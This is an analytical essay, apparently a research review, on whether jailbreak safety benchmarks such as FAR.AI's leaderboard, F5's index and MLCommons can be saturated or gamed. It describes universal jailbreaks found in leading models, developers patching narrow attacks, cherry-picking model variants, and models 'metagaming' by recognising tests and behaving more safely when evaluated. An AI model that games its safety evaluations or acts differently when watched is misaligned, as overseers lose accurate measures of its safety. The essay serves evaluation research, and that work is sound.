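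Multiple-choice questions are only a stand-in for harmful work. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking for an answer under each jailbreak and kept the best result, which fits their aim of modelling a careful attacker but may understate the performance loss. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the least demanding. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing had an average loss of 40%. Zhu and colleagues therefore give good reason to think that jailbroken answers from the best models are useful for questions and short tasks, but it is less clear that they are useful for long projects.

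### The case for a minimum standard

FAR.AI takes the position that a test can be worth running even if it doesn't predict what the strongest attacker could do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Alongside it, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out attacks that a leading model should be able to withstand using defences other developers have already deployed. FAR.AI treats a failure as evidence that the developer could have done better.

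This is a reasonable way to use the scores, because a failure is much easier to interpret than a pass. If a benchmark's attack works, outsiders can use the same attack, so we don't need to assume anything more about their skill. FAR.AI says someone could find the building blocks of some of its successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching. A failure could still be misleading if the judge was wrong or the answers were useless, but people can check both. A pass is informative about outsiders only if their attacks resemble the benchmark's, an assumption that failed badly for Circuit Breakers.

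A minimum standard may also be enough for some decisions. FAR.AI argues that attackers who fail with one model will try others, so overall safety depends heavily on the weakest capable models they can reach. A regulator or government buyer who accepts this needs to identify models with poor safeguards and can ignore small differences among the best. The evidence supports using the scores to identify weak models fairly well, since F5 and FAR.AI agreed that Grok 4.5 was weak.

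The standard still has to keep up with what low-effort attackers can find. In July 2025, F5 Labs reported that a well-publicised attack from early 2024 was working less and less often, while two attacks it had developed still had high success rates. F5 suspected that developers were patching the attacks they had read about without fixing the underlying weaknesses. F5 has a stake in that conclusion, but FAR.AI could test it independently. FAR.AI says it held some attacks back, and running them on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would show whether the two models that passed also resist attacks their developers have not seen.

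## Do refreshed benchmarks themselves get saturated or gamed?

Some refreshed benchmarks are already close to saturation among the strongest models. FAR.AI's leaderboard couldn't separate the best models even when it opened in July 2026. Its 1,500 candidate attacks included no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and Timm and colleagues got the same result for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They tested seven models, and 6 of the 21 possible pairs consist of two unbroken models. The leaderboard can therefore separate at most 15 pairs, a separability of 71%. The results also can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI improved its safeguards between its older model and its newer one.

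The leaderboard is more informative about weaker models. Ten of the red-teamer's candidates were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks stayed about the same or rose.

Part of the problem is the 75% cut-off for a universal jailbreak. A model on which the best candidate succeeds 70% of the time gets the same result as one on which it never succeeds. Timm and colleagues also calculate average attack success rates, which have no cut-off and might distinguish between some of the unbroken models.

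F5's index gets new attack prompts every month, but its best scores are also near the top of what appears to be a 100-point scale. In November 2026, F5 Labs ranked Claude Sonnet 5 first with 98.00. The next eight models scored between 94.61 and 91.78, and the tenth scored 89.15. F5 Labs lists no margins of error for these scores. Because F5's scores move so much from month to month, the order of the models ranked second through ninth is very weak evidence of real differences between them.

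The MLCommons benchmark is further from saturation, because the eight models tested on it gave unsafe responses to 18.65% of attack prompts. But it hasn't yet been run on any of the leading closed models.

### Weak test or strong defence?

Some outside evidence helps interpret FAR.AI's zeros for OpenAI's two unbroken models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had given them. Finding it took six hours of expert work, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

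Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol also has a universal jailbreak, which gets it to help with cyberattacks. Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, the organisation behind the leaderboard, therefore accepts that people can break a model its attacks didn't break.

The GPT-5.5 result is harder to interpret because FAR.AI may have tested the model after OpenAI had changed its safeguards. A configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether OpenAI's fix worked. For GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI's test was most likely too weak to find what others found.

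But the defences also seem strong. Six hours is a long time for specialists who once broke a leading system in ten minutes. Timm and colleagues also ran the first stage of their search on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and still found nothing, even though models are generally easier to jailbreak when they reason less.

An adaptive attack with a fixed budget would help show whether a model passed because its defence is strong or because the test is weak. FAR.AI left such attacks out because of their cost, but Timm and colleagues accept that they are affordable for a handful of prompts. A benchmark could therefore run adaptive attacks only on the few models that pass the cheaper test.

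Suppose attackers may spend up to $5,000 on each of two models that no attack in the original test broke. If they break one for $500 and fail against the other, the original test was too weak, and the models differ a lot in how hard they are to break. If they fail against both, the defences are strong against attackers with that budget, provided the attackers are skilled. Testers could check the attackers' skill by having them attack an older system that other experts have already broken.

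### Scores over successive refreshes

Researchers could test directly whether refreshing prevents saturation by following the same models through several refreshes, adding new models as they came out, and checking each time whether the benchmark still distinguished between the best models. No benchmark maintainer seems to have published such a study.

F5 has the longest run of refreshes, and its top score was 97.81 in December 2025, 98.01 in August 2026 and 98.00 in November. Adding new attacks every month has evidently not kept that score down. One reason may be that the new attacks aren't always harder, as the jump in scores in August suggests.

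There is a small laboratory version of the missing study. Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAS*, trained an attacking model and a target model against each other for three rounds. Both started from Llama 3 8B, and the target had no safety training at first. In each round:

1. The attacker wrote five prompts for each of 5,000 seeds, and the target responded five times to each prompt.
2. A judge, Meta's Llama Guard 2, marked every response as safe or unsafe.
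3. The researchers trained the attacker to prefer prompts that had worked, and the target to prefer its safe responses.

They kept every version of both models and ran each attacker against each target. The table gives the attack success rates.

| | Target 0 | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 0 | 54.89% | 16.44% | 6.33% | 3.12% |
| Attacker 1 | 88.21% | 59.02% | 14.55% | 7.08% |
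| Attacker 2 | 91.28% | 90.55% | 51.47% | 24.92% |
| Attacker 3 | 95.17% | 97.06% | 92.93% | 73.97% |

A benchmark that always used attacker 0 would be close to saturated by the third round, with an ASR of 3.12%. One that updated its attacker every round would give the newest target ASRs of 55%, 59%, 51% and 74%, so refreshing works in the sense that it leaves plenty of room for scores to rise or fall.

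However, attacker 3 breaks the three older targets between 93% and 97% of the time, so it hardly separates them. It makes target 0, which had no safety training, look slightly safer than target 1. Someone who followed only the newest target's scores would conclude that the models had become less safe, although attackers 0, 1 and 2 all did worse against each new target.

These were small models, and three rounds is a short series. The attacker may also have learned to exploit Llama Guard's mistakes, which would inflate the later success rates. Diao and colleagues report that the attacker also became much more successful against Llama 3 70B, a model outside the training loop. This suggests the attacker learned more than the quirks of one target, but it doesn't rule out judge errors.

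### Training against the generator

A developer can train for a benchmark without having its prompts. If the program that writes them is public, the developer can run it and train on the output. Every prompt in the next release may be new and still come from the same program as some of the model's training data.

*SEAS* shows how large the effect can be. Each target trained on prompts from the previous round's attacker, and that attacker's ASR fell from 55% to 16%, from 59% to 15% and from 51% to 25%. The next attacker's ASRs against the same targets were 59%, 51% and 74%. A benchmark with an unchanged generator would have recorded a big improvement each time, even though there was little or no improvement against an attacker one step ahead.

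The training still made the target safer in general. On two public sets of harmful prompts, its ASR fell from 24.86% to 5.14% and from 20.36% to 2.50%. But its 3.12% ASR against attacker 0 understates its vulnerability to attacker 3.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, go further by training one model to play both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request. As the defender, it responds to the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model scores the exchange, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker also wins if the defender refuses a harmless request, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything.

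Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reached an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy, the defender would respond safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. If some prompt led to a response that scored below zero, the attacker would use it, and the defender would then do better to refuse. But "safe" means safe according to the judge, and they acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

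They trained five Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5 14B, the largest.

| Test | Type | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Fixed prompts | 74.2% | 37.2% | 50% |
| DAN | Fixed prompts | 21.7% | 10.6% | 51% |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | Fixed prompts | 13.1% | 6.4% | 52% |
| PAIR | Adaptive | 21.8% | 10.8% | 51% |
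| AutoDAN | Adaptive | 17.0% | 10.5% | 38% |
| X-Teaming | Adaptive, whole conversations | 76% | 66% | 13% |

The training requests came from the WildJailbreak collection, but the model improved about as much on DAN and HarmBench, so familiarity with the source probably doesn't explain the gains. The gains also carried over fully to PAIR and partly to AutoDAN. They were smallest against X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages, whereas the self-play game had only one message per side. A benchmark of single prompts would have shown the model's failures falling by half, even though X-Teaming would still have succeeded two times out of three.

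For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same model on a fixed set of attacks. It soon became almost perfectly safe against those attacks, but its ASR on WildJailbreak was 50.5%, compared with 37.2% for the self-play model. On DAN the two methods were about equal. The main results for adaptive attacks include only the original and self-play models, so they don't show whether self-play also protects better than fixed-attack training against PAIR or X-Teaming.

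Any developer could easily do this kind of training. The full run took about three and a half hours for Llama 3.1 8B, roughly as long as training on fixed attacks.

The training looks the same whether the developer wants a safer model or a better score, so results are a better guide than intent to whether it counts as gaming. A gain is real to the extent that it carries over to attackers whose methods differ from those of the benchmark's generator. If the attack success rate falls by half on the benchmark but only by an eighth against those attackers, most of the apparent gain is specific to the test.

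The gain should also not come from refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tried an existing defence, LLM-LAT, on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it nearly eliminated harmful responses, but the share of harmless requests the model answered on one test fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. A jailbreak benchmark without harmless requests would have ranked this model near the top even though it was almost useless.

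Timm and colleagues suggest that developers use their benchmark's attack generator to produce millions of attacks as data for building safeguards. This makes sense for a minimum standard, since a model that resists every combination of common attacks has met the standard even if it was trained on them. But the leaderboard will saturate sooner if developers take the advice, and FAR.AI plans to raise the standard over time.

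### Patching the attack and missing the weakness

Developers can also block specific attacks they learn about without fixing the underlying weakness. There is some evidence of this for safety tests. FAR.AI rewrote the public techniques in its toolkit because it expected such patches. F5's *Adversarial Poetry and the Efficacy of AI Guardrails* reports that models did substantially better on public attack datasets than on new variations of the same attacks. F5's researchers suspect overfitting to public data but give no figures for this comparison.

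Patches can be broad. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Testers can check whether a company's patch is narrow by trying close variants of the original attack. If the original fails but the variants work, the patch is narrow.

Confidentiality agreements often prevent outside benchmark maintainers from adding newly discovered jailbreaks to their next release. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but people who submit them must agree not to disclose their findings. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Maintainers therefore have to rely more on attacks that are already public. Anthropic has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which lets people publish their findings after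 agreeing on the timing with the company.

A developer could also train its model to write responses that the judge scores as safe even when they contain harmful help. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a company doing this to a safety leaderboard, but the risk is plausible because training methods such as self-play already use a judge to reward the model. Liu and colleagues checked for this by scoring the adaptive attacks with judges not used in training, and the self-play models still did better than the original models.

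### Submitting the best of many variants

The best evidence of selective submission comes from outside safety testing. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where people compare responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several variants of a model there before release and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

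Picking the best of many variants improves a score even if they are all equally good. Suppose a company runs 27 equally robust variants on a jailbreak benchmark with 100 goals, and each has a true ASR of 20%. The standard error of each score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} = 4 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the errors are independent, the luckiest of 27 variants will score, on average, about two standard errors below its true ASR. The company could then publish an ASR of about 12%. With 500 goals, the best variant would still average about 16.4%. New prompts don't prevent this if the company can test all its variants on them before choosing which result to publish.

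MLCommons and FAR.AI avoid the main problem, selective submission, by choosing for themselves which publicly available models to test. Maple and colleagues gave developers 14 days' notice but would have withheld a named result only if the model's licence prohibited benchmarking, and no licence did. Selective submission is a bigger risk when companies produce their own results, because outsiders rarely know how many versions the companies tested.

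### Recognising the test

A model might also behave more safely because it detects that it is being tested. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a response will be graded or monitored. It argues that a test on which the model does this can be treated much like a contaminated one. OpenAI used another model to look for metagaming and found more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 on a set of tests. Metagaming was very rare in simulations of ordinary use.

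Outside testers got mixed results on how often GPT-5.6 Sol detects that it is being tested. The UK institute found signs of this in 3.2% of cases in one evaluation and 9% in another. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found them in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But the newer model may simply have reported suspected tests less often. In one of Apollo's tests, it also completely misidentified the test's purpose in roughly 70% of samples.

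These tests all covered deception, sabotage and similar behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreak scores. The problem may be smaller for jailbreaks, because a model that refuses whatever looks like a test should also refuse real attacks that look the same. Recognising a test could also have the opposite effect and make a model more careless, because it believes nothing is at stake. New prompts help if a model recognises the old wording, but much less if it recognises the style.

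### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The main defence against gaming is to withhold parts of the benchmark, and MLCommons and FAR.AI withhold different parts. MLCommons publishes its scoring rules and the judge's overall error rates. It withholds the attack prompts, the code and the names of the attacks in each category, along with the judge's models, instructions and thresholds. FAR.AI publishes its judge's design, which is three scoring tasks given to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and the thresholds. It removed details of successful jailbreaks from the public report and, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, deliberately left some attacks out of the tests.

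Before publication, however, FAR.AI sent the full report to the leading AI companies so that they could correct errors and improve their security. This was responsible, because people could otherwise keep using the jailbreaks, but it also gave the companies the details they would need for a narrow patch before the next round. FAR.AI could check for such patches with the attacks it held back.

Testing a closed model reveals the prompts to the company that runs it, because they go through its servers. MLCommons started with open-weight models partly so that it could control who keeps the data. Some companies' terms of service may also forbid adversarial testing. Leaving out closed models means the benchmark has no results for models that many people use.

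Maple and colleagues also withhold each named model's results by type of harm. A buyer can see a model's overall grade but not whether it is especially weak on, say, weapons. They withhold these results because they can't yet calculate proper margins of error for them, and because attackers could use them to find the weakest model.

To make up for the secrecy, MLCommons keeps full records of prompts, responses and scores for authorised auditors and researchers. This access has so far included a review of the attack code by an MLCommons member organisation. That review is useful, but one by someone with no connection to MLCommons would be more convincing.

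JailbreakBench's submission rules reflect the case for openness, which is that other people can find mistakes. For example, anyone with MLCommons's 859 labelled responses could probably work out why the judge's reported false-alarm rate doesn't fit the overall scores, but those responses aren't public. Maple and colleagues themselves had trouble reproducing the success rates in some of the papers they took their attacks from, which they attributed to different definitions of success, different judges and newer models. Outsiders who want to reproduce the MLCommons results will have even less information to work with.

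Maple and colleagues reply that developers can train on open prompts and tune their models to open judges, which raises scores without making the models more robust. Published attacks can also help people misuse open-weight models, which nobody can patch once others have downloaded them.

Maintainers of a refreshed benchmark, unlike those of a fixed one, could publish each release's prompts and responses after replacing them. Outsiders could then check the old scores while the current prompts stayed private. Misuse would still be a risk, because old attacks may still work on models that people have already downloaded. Developers could also learn the generator's style from the old prompts, so the maintainers would have to change the attacks as well as the wording.
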